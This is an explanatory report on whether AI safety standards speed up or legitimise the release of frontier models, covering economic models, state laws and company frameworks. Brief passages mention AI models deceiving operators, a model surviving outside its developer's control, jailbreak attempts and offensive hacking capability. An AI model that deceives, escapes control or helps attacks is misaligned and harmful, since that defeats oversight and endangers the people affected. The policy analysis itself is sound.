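# Do AI safety standards speed up or legitimise the commercial release of frontier systems?

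## What the question asks and who disagrees

AI safety standards are requirements that an artificial intelligence system or its developer must meet or has promised to meet. Since 2023, companies, standards bodies and governments have written them for the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their declared purpose is to prevent harm, but they also affect sales. A standard can keep a model off the market, but it can also give the developer something to show a regulator, a customer or a legislator inclined to vote for stricter rules. Lawyers, developers, campaigners and AI researchers disagree about which effect is larger, partly because they use the same words for different things.

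### Systems, deployment and three kinds of standard

A frontier system is a general-purpose AI model, or a product built on one, at or near the highest capability available at the time. Policy texts often define the term differently. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They acknowledged a drawback, that somebody has to judge the danger before anyone knows whether the rule applies. Some of them preferred a definition based on new and broad capabilities, which is closer to the one used here. They also considered a cruder test, the amount of computation used in training, with 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations as an example threshold. A regulator can check that figure before training starts, but better algorithms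 extract more capability from the same computation every year, so increasingly capable models would fall below the threshold.

Governments have not settled which companies frontier AI rules should cover. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Australia's government announced binding rules in November 2026 for companies working on "the most sophisticated models", but the law firm Piper Alderman pointed out in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the announcement set no threshold.

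Deployment means making a system available to users or customers, either a restricted group or everyone. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had paused the *general* release of new advanced models, but such a pause does not by itself rule out supplying a model to selected customers. Use inside the company does not count as deployment, although Anderljung and colleagues noted that developers often try models on hired testers and use them internally first, which blurs the boundary.

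"Safety standard" covers three things. A technical standard is a specification, usually from an expert body, of how to build, measure or test something. A company framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it requires before training or release continues. A binding rule is a law or regulation backed by penalties. In practice, the three depend on one another. European product legislation has long set general requirements and left technical standards to specify what terms such as "sufficiently robust" mean. From the start of 2027, the RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It can also be unclear whether a framework is voluntary or binding. When the White House was close to finishing a framework for reviewing models before release,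 *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether it was voluntary among the open questions.

### Accelerating and legitimising

A standard accelerates deployment if it leads companies to release systems earlier, to more users, or with greater capabilities than they otherwise would. A standard can increase one of these while reducing another. For example, a test that delays a model's release by two months may still gain it more users if hospitals and banks that would have refused an untested model buy a tested one.

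Legitimising a deployment means winning acceptance for it, and at least three audiences matter. The law may permit a release, buyers may regard it as safe enough to purchase, and the public and its representatives may tolerate it. Acceptance by one audience does not guarantee acceptance by another, and it may be only partial. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November 2026 that government agencies or licensed third parties should test advanced models, but that companies which comply should remain liable in tort, meaning that people harmed could still sue them for damages. Under that scheme, a developer would gain permission to release a model but no protection from such lawsuits. A safe harbour would provide both, by limiting liability for developers that follow specified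 practices.

Public acceptance is harder to observe. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported the view that voters in the 2026 midterm elections had signalled they were "unhappy about AI". Anderljung and colleagues cited two American polls that found 52 and 70 per cent support for a regulator that approves certain AI systems in advance. The polls suggest that people want such a regulator, but do not show whether they would accept the systems it approves.

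"Legitimise" is neutral as defined here, since acceptance may be deserved, but critics usually mean undeserved acceptance. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* of "weak regulation that serves to legitimize the AI industry's behavior", and considered it as harmful as no regulation. Yew and Judge (2025) extended the suspicion to engineering in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, which examined privacy tools, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) as ways for companies to influence the law.

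Either effect can occur alone. Anderljung and colleagues wanted tests for dangerous capabilities to become cheaper and more automatic. If a shared automated test suite cut a developer's checks from three weeks to two days, the model would come out 19 days sooner, but the suite would not legitimise the release if no court, customer or voter had heard of it. The RAISE Act is closer to the reverse case. Its main duties are to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and none of these imposes a waiting period. A developer with the paperwork ready can release on the day it had planned and say that it complies with a state safety law.

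### Compared with what?

Most claims that a standard speeds up or slows down release leave out half of the comparison. Suppose a law requires developers to submit each finished frontier model to a 60-day safety test before release. One model is ready on day 0 and passes the test.

| What would have happened without the test | Release date without it | Effect of the test |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Day 0 | Release comes 60 days later |
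| A ban | Never | Release becomes possible |
| An open-ended official review that takes 120 days | Day 120 | Release comes 60 days sooner |
| A 60-day test that the company would have run anyway | Day 60 | No change in date |

The test is the same in every row. A company lobbyist who calls it a delay and a campaigner who calls it a licence to sell can both be right, because the lobbyist is thinking of the first row and the campaigner is thinking of the second.

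The comparison is harder when nobody knows what would have happened without the test. Let *q* be the probability that, without it, lawmakers react to some scandal by halting all releases for a year, starting on day 0. The expected delay without the test is then 365*q* days. If adopting the test removes the threat of a halt entirely, the company does better with the test, on timing alone, whenever 365*q* is greater than 60, or *q* is above about 16 per cent. A developer who puts the risk at one in four therefore has a purely commercial reason to support the rule, while somebody who wanted the halt has a reason to oppose it. The weak point is the assumption that the test removes the threat. It might leave *q* unchanged, or raise it if testers find something alarming or lawmakers learn from the test how to write a stricter law.

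By Amodei's account, 60 days is long enough to matter commercially. Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quoted him calling this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has an interest in presenting his company's restraint as a real sacrifice, but the comparison with the usual lead is reasonable. He also asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Unlike the wait in the invented law above, this one would apply before a company uses a new model to build its successors, so a company could comply fully and still sell the model on day 0.

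### The AI system as a product

Any test before release treats the AI system as a bounded product that its maker finishes, tests against requirements and then sells. Medicines are the usual comparison. Anderljung and colleagues compared a licence for wide deployment to the rule that companies may sell a drug only after proper testing.

When the question is whether a product meets a set of requirements, a failure becomes a defect for the maker to repair, and a pass becomes a reason to proceed. Even before testing begins, this framing leaves out whether anyone should build the product. In *Against AI Half Measures*, the legal scholars Hartzog, Richards and colleagues object that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether some AI systems should exist at all. By contrast, Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), treats the size of the risk as something that developers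 and governments can change, so that how to build AI matters as well as whether to build it.

A frontier model may also be too open-ended for the comparison to hold. A tablet's chemistry stays the same after sale, but customers can train a language model further on their own data, connect it to search engines and other software, or phrase requests in ways that bring out abilities its developer had not seen. Years after the release of OpenAI's GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform. Anderljung and colleagues therefore thought a single test before sale would not be enough. They proposed a light repeat of the risk assessment every three months or so after sale, and the legal and technical means to withdraw a model quickly. They also considered licensing development itself, since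 a model can be stolen before its release.

### How the idea arose

*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but did not claim to speak for those organisations. It argued that frontier models should themselves be regulated because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and the models spread quickly through copying, open publication or theft. It proposed processes for writing safety standards, reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are doing, and ways of enforcing compliance, up to government licences for the riskiest models. It called self-regulation an important first step that would probably not be enough.

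The paper proposes a scheme for deciding whether to release a model based on its assessed risk. If assessors find no severe risk, the developer releases the model without extra restrictions. If they find none but remain unsure, the developer releases it with closer monitoring and tighter control over who receives its trained parameters. These restrictions could be lifted after perhaps 12 months if no problems emerge. If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer adds guardrails such as identity checks on customers. If nobody can reduce a model's severe risks with enough confidence, the developer does not release it and should consider deleting it. So although the paper was written to restrain frontier AI, three of the four outcomes allow some form of release. How many models fall into each class depends on where assessors set the risk thresholds, which the paper left open.

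Company policies along similar lines followed within months. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both called for stronger safeguards as models' dangerous capabilities increased. The objection also dates from 2023, when Woodrow Hartzog, who co-wrote *Against AI Half Measures*, urged Congress to go beyond half measures, according to Boston University's *We Need Stronger Safeguards from Artificial Intelligence*. Binding rules took longer, and California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, came into force only in January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the start of 2027.

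### Five positions

Hartzog and colleagues argue that standards entrench the industry. They say audits, certificates and ethics codes give the impression that lawmakers have done enough, while companies turn the procedures into box-ticking and carry on with the same business.

Amodei argues that standards make responsible scaling possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that rivals start to compete on safety. He also concludes that capability improvement must slow, so he is not simply arguing for faster release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to race on capability to set its example, and so draws others into that race too.

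Others worry that standards slow useful products. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide that takes no side on particular policies, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) warn that burdensome compliance or unclear liability could make models too cautious to help with complex or sensitive subjects.

A fourth position is that standards protect large firms from rivals, because a fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for a small company. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, which supports regulation, acknowledges that incumbents often prefer binding rules for this reason. An essay in Lawfare responds that several common complaints about AI bills, including this one, easily become objections to any law.

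Finally, some regard today's standards as useful first steps towards stricter limits. GovAI's report on SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (2026), presents the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, yet in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) he called Amodei's proposals "a step in the right direction, but not far enough".

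These positions conflict less than their holders make it sound. A rule can slow a useful product and shut out a small rival at the same time. It can also delay release compared with no rule while making a ban less likely. The real conflict is between the first position and the last. Hartzog and Lifland could agree on every weakness of a given rule and still disagree about whether to pass it, because one expects a weak rule to satisfy the demand for a strong one and the other expects it to make a strong one easier to pass later.

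## How developers respond when safety becomes cheaper or compulsory

The comparisons so far assumed a finished model that faced a test, a ban or no rule at all, but a developer can also change what it builds. If a new technique or a shared test suite makes each model safer, the company may use the gain to build something more capable or to release it more widely. This would be risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a protective measure has made each unit of activity safer. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *notes on risk compensation* cites a classic example, the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The essay adds that the evidence for a large effect seems especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series.

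For AI developers there are mostly formal models, and these disagree about whether safer technology makes companies more reckless or more careful.

### The tradeoff between safety and performance

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed one such model in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a team that built an interactive version with Trager, introduces it with a hypothetical case. Researchers discover how to make many AI systems behave as intended with little loss of performance, and every company learns the method. The team then asks why, several years later, the systems on the market are as risky as before.

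In the model, a curve shows the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. Accepting more risk allows a more capable system, which brings a larger benefit if no disaster happens. A safety advance shifts the curve, so the developer could either keep the same performance and gain safety, or build a more capable system that would previously have been too dangerous.

Suppose, hypothetically, that total risk equals the hazard per unit of performance multiplied by performance. If a safety advance halves the hazard per unit, doubling performance would cancel the reduction in risk.

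| Developer's response | Hazard per unit | Performance | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advance | 2% | 1 | 2% |
| Performance unchanged | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| Performance rises by half | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Performance rises two and a half times | 1% | 2.5 | 2.5% |

Total risk rises whenever performance grows by a larger factor than the hazard shrinks. Here the hazard halves, so total risk rises only if performance more than doubles. In the third row, the developer gives up half the safety gain, and the system is still both safer and more capable than before the advance.

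If a developer overrates a safeguard, even a modest response can leave everyone worse off. A commenter on *notes on risk compensation* pointed out that developers respond to the safety they believe they have gained, which can differ from the actual gain. Suppose a developer believes the hazard has halved, perhaps because it relied on a safety benchmark that mostly tracks capability, when the hazard has really fallen from 2% to 1.8%. It raises performance to 1.5, which looks prudent, but total risk rises to 2.7%.

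### How far a single developer would go

The example leaves open how much performance a developer would choose to add. *notes on risk compensation* models this choice for a company with no rivals. Let *S* be the safety work that outsiders have already done, and *C* the capability that the developer then chooses. The system avoids catastrophe with probability *e*<sup>−*C*/*S*</sup>, which falls with capability and rises with safety work. The developer gets a benefit of *C* + *k* if there is no catastrophe and zero if there is one. The constant *k* is therefore the value the developer places on a world without advanced AI, relative to a catastrophe. The developer maximises its expected benefit, *e*<sup>−*C*/*S*</sup>(*C* + *k*). Setting the derivative with respect to *C* to zero gives *C* = *S* − *k*, as long as that is not negative.

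If *k* = 1 and safety work *S* = 2, the developer chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is about 61 per cent. If outsiders then double their safety work to 4, the chance of survival would rise to 78 per cent with capability unchanged. But the developer triples capability to 3, and the chance of survival falls to 47 per cent, while the developer's expected benefit rises from 1.2 to 1.9. With *k* = 0, the developer offsets all safety work exactly, and the chance of survival stays at 37 per cent. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if *k* is negative, which means the developer thinks life without AI would be worse than the catastrophe.

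These results depend on the formula, and the essay's author says they do not show whether the effect is large for AI. Exact offsetting when *k* = 0 is not unique to the exponential formula, since it also occurs with a survival probability of 1 − *C*<sup>2</sup>/*S*. Modeling Cooperation is more sceptical that safety advances would raise total risk. In Trager's model, this requires an advance that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins the competition, and the team thinks it highly unlikely in practice. Much weaker assumptions are enough for part of the safety gain to be offset.

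Timing also matters, because if outsiders improve safety after a developer has settled on a capability level, the developer can no longer adjust that level in response and the whole gain goes to safety. A fix to a model already on sale is closer to this case than a technique that arrives while the developer is planning its next model. Over several generations of models, though, developers have time to react.

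### Whether developers are holding back

A developer can offset a safety advance by building a more capable system only if it has been holding back on capability. If it already builds the most capable system it can, whatever the danger, every safety advance reduces risk. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit on capability the performance boundary and concludes, surprisingly, that safety advances may do the most good among companies that care little about safety. Among somewhat careful companies, a small advance may encourage bolder development, and only a large one is sure to help.

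In the comments on *notes on risk compensation*, one reader doubted that developers were showing any meaningful restraint and thought they might never do so. The author agreed that there was little so far, but expected more once systems promised enormous benefits alongside large risks. Anthropic's decisions in 2026 to pause general releases and delay a training run suggest that developers have begun to show restraint, at least at one company. If a developer is withholding a finished model on safety grounds, a better safeguard or a test that the model passes would bring it to market.

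The same commenter also argued that much safety work, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, measures how dangerous a system is rather than directly making it safer. If developers disagree about the danger, the most optimistic one goes ahead, and a shared, accurate picture of the risk prevents this. A testing standard can therefore slow development even where a cheaper safeguard would speed it up. The effect depends on the findings, since a reassuring result may remove fears that were holding a developer back.

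### Adding competitors

When developers compete, one that improves its model may take customers from another, while a disaster hurts them both. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) express this in equations in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the market equals its share of the total performance of all developers. The winner collects a prize unless a developer causes a disaster, in which case all developers suffer a loss.

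Performance is *p* = *BX*<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>, and safety, expressed as the odds that a developer causes no disaster, is *s* = *AX*<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup>*p*<sup>−θ</sup>, where *X*<sub>p</sub> and *X*<sub>s</sub> are the computing power used for each. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to computing power, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. If a developer doubles both *X*<sub>p</sub> and *X*<sub>s</sub>, its safety odds are multiplied by 2<sup>α−θβ</sup>. With α and β both at 0.5, the odds fall by about 16 per cent if θ is 1.5 and rise by about 19 per cent if θ is 0.5.

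This is why cheaper computing can make competing developers more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues found that, when the developers are identical, a lower price reduces safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β, meaning that making systems safe gets harder faster than spending can keep up. They had little evidence on whether this holds for AI. Experiments support the power law for performance fairly well, but the evidence for safety comes from a few benchmarks.

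The tradeoff can disappear if buyers insist on safety. Few people would buy a fast self-driving car that often crashed, so in that market θ may be close to zero or even negative, and money spent on improving the product also makes it safer. A standard that lets customers tell safe systems from unsafe ones could push a market in this direction. The developer would then release more and take less risk, as defenders of responsible scaling hope.

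Helping only the more careful developer does not reliably improve safety. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough computing subsidy to one developer brings the probability of disaster close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can bring the competitors level and intensify the race. Support for a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often lowered overall safety. If a safety reputation works like a small subsidy, by winning a careful company a few more customers, Amodei's "race to the top" has the same weakness. This is only an analogy, since the model includes neither reputations nor rivals that win customers by copying the careful company's safeguards.

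### Which company has to meet the standard

So far safety has become cheaper. A rule can also make it compulsory, and then it matters who must comply, because many AI products pass through two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for hospitals, banks or some other use. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled the dealings between them as a game with this order of moves:

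1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies bargain over how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model to a chosen level of safety and performance, or walks away.
4. The specialist improves it further, or walks away.
5. The finished product earns revenue, and the companies divide it as agreed.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level. The companies split the revenue equally, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, the generalist builds to a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

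Now suppose the law requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, slightly less than the companies were already delivering. The generalist moves first and knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 from any starting point, so it can stop its own safety work and raise its profit to 0.245. The specialist does all the safety work and earns a profit of about 0.005, which it still prefers to walking away with nothing. The product ends up at 0.49, slightly less safe than with no law. On these figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, in the worst case by nearly a quarter.

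Laufer and colleagues analysed the same case and let the companies renegotiate their revenue split after the rule is introduced. The generalist then takes about 88 per cent of the revenue and the specialist's profit falls to zero, but safety is again 0.49. They prove that, in this version of the game, some weak minimum on the specialist alone will reduce safety however the companies divide the revenue, provided each gets a share. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety in this way. Strictly speaking, the effect is crowding out rather than risk compensation, because the generalist does less safety work when the specialist has to do more.

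The result changes if a standard requires the generalist to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1. Safety doubles from 0.50 to 1, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could not achieve this simply by promising to meet those levels. Once the generalist had spent the money to reach 0.5, the specialist would do better by adding only 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 it promised. The generalist would foresee this and not spend the money. A legal requirement makes both promises credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. This motive is more innocent than keeping out small rivals, though the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

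They also claim gains in performance, but these depend on how safety work and performance work affect each other's costs. In their illustration with one generalist and three specialists, standards for both the generalist and the specialists raise safety but leave performance unchanged. In simulations where safety work makes performance work cheaper, both companies invest in both and exceed the required safety level. Where each kind of work makes the other more expensive, companies have less incentive to invest in performance.

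The backfiring result applies to the rival proposal to regulate only the uses of AI models. It is not an argument against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which place their duties on frontier developers, the generalists in this model. Even for use-only regulation, the result requires that the generalist was already doing some safety work that it could withdraw. The model also assumes that buyers pay for safety and that penalties ensure everybody complies.

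### Racing when everybody shares the risk

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three labs. The race covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

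Gan started from a worked example by the AI Futures Project in which the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. He assumed that racing labs put 50 per cent of their computing power into research, 5 per cent into safety and the rest into serving customers. He then chose the strength of the commercial contest so that a race would produce that figure. With this setting, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. He compared the race with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximises their joint payoff.

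| Arrangement | Share of computing power for research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Three labs race, each with 25% for safety | 75% | 54% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% on its own | 35% at its two rivals | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The second row shows risk compensation again. When every lab has to devote more to safety, the labs respond by racing harder, until research takes up all the computing power they have left. Gan also tried making safety research 25 per cent more productive. The probability of catastrophe would have fallen from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs had kept the same pace, but they sped up and it fell only to 66 per cent. Safety improved in every case he tested with more productive safety research, but the faster race cancelled between 26 and 34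 per cent of the gain.

The racing labs accept a month's delay only if it cuts the hazard by 33 times as much as labs under a common rule would require. Most of the difference comes from the prize. Each lab also ignores the danger to the other two, which makes the prize more tempting. Under the common rule with no limit on delay, the period would last 69 months.

Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. He concluded that the accord would not slow the race, since each lab would still gain as much by speeding up. The accord's audits might lower the risk by leading labs to do more safety work, and he used the second row of the table to show how large this effect could be. He did not model the audits themselves, so the result does not show whether they would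 catch a dangerous system.

The figures describe a scenario, and the conclusion is partly built into the assumptions. Gan fixed the labs' research share at 50 per cent and then needed a strong contest to explain it. When he lowered the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25 per cent, the gap between racing and a common rule shrank from 69 percentage points to 21. Below about 12 per cent he could not fit the model, because the labs would exceed the assumed research share even without a prize. He cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, so the figures are not directly comparable, but anyone who shares the typical researcher's view has little reason to accept his numbers.

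Gan's model is also a limited guide to commercial release, because the labs' payoff excludes revenue from customers during the takeoff. It describes how fast labs develop AI but hardly covers when they sell it. Under the common rule, research uses almost no computing power, and the share that serves customers rises from 45 to about 95 per cent. A strict limit on development could therefore widen the use of existing AI models while delaying better ones. Gan notes this shift, but his model has no prices or demand, and he does not claim that customers would gain overall.

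### When safety progress makes restraint easier

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result about safety research in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, at any speed from zero to one. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when at least one firm is ahead of the threshold. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

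Suppose the hazard beyond the threshold is a constant λ. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the main kind studied keeps both at the threshold permanently. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Between these two values, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

With α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard of 0.3, the firms race if safety advances at half the maximum speed, because the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of the maximum, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same hazard is enough to rule out unconditional racing. A firm that keeps pace with safety now gives up only a tenth of its speed. In Gan's model, labs use part of a safety gain to go faster, whereas here a safety gain can turn racing firms into careful ones. The careful firms also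 develop faster than they could safely have done before, so in this model safety work can both allow quicker releases and reduce danger.

Safety progress does not always end the race. If the hazard grows steadily as the leader pulls away, firms may still race at some intermediate levels of risk, even when safety advances almost as fast as development can. At those levels, a firm that slows down alone still loses, sometimes by very little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows temporarily while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced. Both would be better off if they both slowed down. A standard that each firm trusted the other to follow might be enough to bring that about, without a fine large enough to outweigh the profits from racing.

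That trust is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival doesn't know about it. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can keep pace only if the lag is short enough, because a long one lets a firm that cheats build up a large lead before anybody reacts. If rivals first hear of a model when it goes on sale, a compulsory 60-day test before release lengthens the lag and may make it more attractive to race ahead in secret. Requiring firms to report the model's capabilities when the test begins would remove this problem.

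### From the models to real companies

None of the models includes a measurement of how AI developers respond to a safety standard. Each also leaves out something that is central to another. Fudenberg and Koh's firms cannot do safety research, Gan's labs cannot change how much of it they do, and Jensen and colleagues' developers choose once and never see what their rivals have chosen. Nobody has estimated how much extra capability a company builds or releases when a given hazard falls, which is the quantity that determined the result in the invented example. It is also unclear whether safety is a single quantity. A new safeguard could make a model harder to misuse for cyberattacks without making it less likely to deceive its operators.

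Companies' decisions may also depend on factors that a tradeoff curve leaves out. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* observes that the loss of usefulness is only one predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, and perhaps not the main one. A measure that barely reduces usefulness may still be rejected because an influential person dislikes it, and reducing the loss further would not change that.

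The closest thing to a historical case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. *notes on risk compensation* suggests this as a possible example of compensation, because the technique makes AI more reliable, other things being equal, and so may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. The paper gives no evidence that this happened.

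Risk compensation would be difficult to show, because the training that makes a model safer also makes it better at following instructions, and so easier to sell. A company might release a model sooner because it worries less about safety, which would be risk compensation. It might also do so because customers now want the model, which would be an ordinary product improvement, like a self-driving car that sells because it is safe. The release date alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Better evidence would be a record of a developer holding a model back on safety grounds, then releasing it once this training had made it reliable enough.

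## Company safety frameworks and the decision to release

In August and September 2026, OpenAI held up parts of the work on GPT-6 Astra because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems, added safeguards, and then put it on sale. OpenAI was following its own Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy. These company frameworks are more closely tied to the decision to release than any other kind of safety standard, because the same company writes the rules, runs the tests and sells the model.

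The general design goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wanted each developer to state in advance when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable without better protections. METR thought that good policies of this kind, if widely adopted, would significantly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but it did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough.

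### From a test result to a release

OpenAI took Astra through all the steps of such a policy, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how they applied to cybersecurity:

1. OpenAI tests what the model can do, using benchmarks and the judgement of security experts.
2. It compares the results with a threshold. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.
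3. A Critical model needs safeguards against malicious users and against harmful actions that the model takes unprompted.
4. OpenAI decides whether the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough for release.
5. It publishes its reasons.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. When experts tested it on a well-protected browser, it built an attack that escaped the browser and ran commands on the computer.

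A framework like this can stop a release only if the company suspects that a model has crossed the threshold before the safeguards exist, or if it builds the safeguards and finds that they fail. Otherwise, the question becomes which safeguards must be ready rather than whether to release the model, and engineers can schedule that work.

A company that keeps to its framework releases a product once both the product and the required safeguards are ready. If the product is ready to sell on day 40 and the safeguards are ready on day 25, the framework causes no delay. If the safeguards aren't ready until day 60, it delays the release by 20 days. If nobody can build the safeguards, the framework works as a ban. More effort can make the safeguards ready sooner, so a company in a hurry will put more engineers on them, as supporters of these policies hope. But nothing in the five steps requires the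 company to show that a release is worth the remaining risk, or to consult the people who would bear that risk.

The decision about the safeguards is also less strict than the threshold suggests. OpenAI tested Astra on a collection of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not state a minimum score for release, so outsiders can't tell whether it would ever have judged the safeguards inadequate.

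The conditional form made the frameworks easy to adopt. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that companies can accept them without agreeing that major risks are close. They need only agree that certain protections would be needed if certain capabilities arrived. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they intended to have one.

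*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post about this pledge, welcomed it but complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing documents said or whether companies followed them. It said the public discussion only noted which companies had a safety plan. If that is right, a company gains some legitimacy from having a framework, whatever it contains.

### The dispute of 2023

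The policies drew criticism as soon as they appeared. Campos (2023), in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, compared them with practice in other dangerous industries. Campos, who had been working on AI in European and international standards bodies, argued that anyone managing a dangerous activity should first state how much risk is acceptable, as a probability and a severity. America's nuclear regulator, for instance, expects reactor designs to keep core damage below one event in 10,000 years.

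The scaling policies defined limits by capability instead. One proposed limit was a model that would make most people with a life-sciences degree about as effective at developing a bioweapon as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked why "most" was the right threshold, and whether it would be fine if only a tenth of them gained that ability. Anthropic's first policy called it "unlikely" that a certain class of model could survive on its own outside the company's control. He pointed out that "unlikely" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand, and that nobody could later show the company had been wrong.

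He also objected to what he called the white knight clause. METR had suggested that a developer might continue past its own limits if less careful rivals were racing ahead, provided it told its board, its employees and the authorities. Campos thought the clause "kills commitments" because every AI company thinks of itself as one of the good ones. Anthropic had adopted a weaker version of the clause.

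Campos proposed renaming responsible scaling policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments". He argued that "responsible scaling" presumes the result of the safety test, because it implies that scaling will continue. A commenter on another essay made the same point with the phrase "responsible fishing policy", which readers would not take for a plan to stop fishing. Campos also wanted each policy to state that it might not be sufficient and that governments should not adopt it as law, and to point to a separate list of measures that would be sufficient.

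Christiano (2023) defended responsible scaling policies in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, but accepted some of the objections to them. He estimated that a very good policy, well implemented, might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold. He added that this would still leave a lot of risk, and that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it caused a 1 per cent risk of extinction. He also had doubts about the policies' name. He supported the policies because he thought they create urgency about protective measures, make a pause more likely if those measures are late, and give outsiders something definite to criticise. He also expected them to make effective regulation easier, and said he would have significant reservations if he thought they made it harder.

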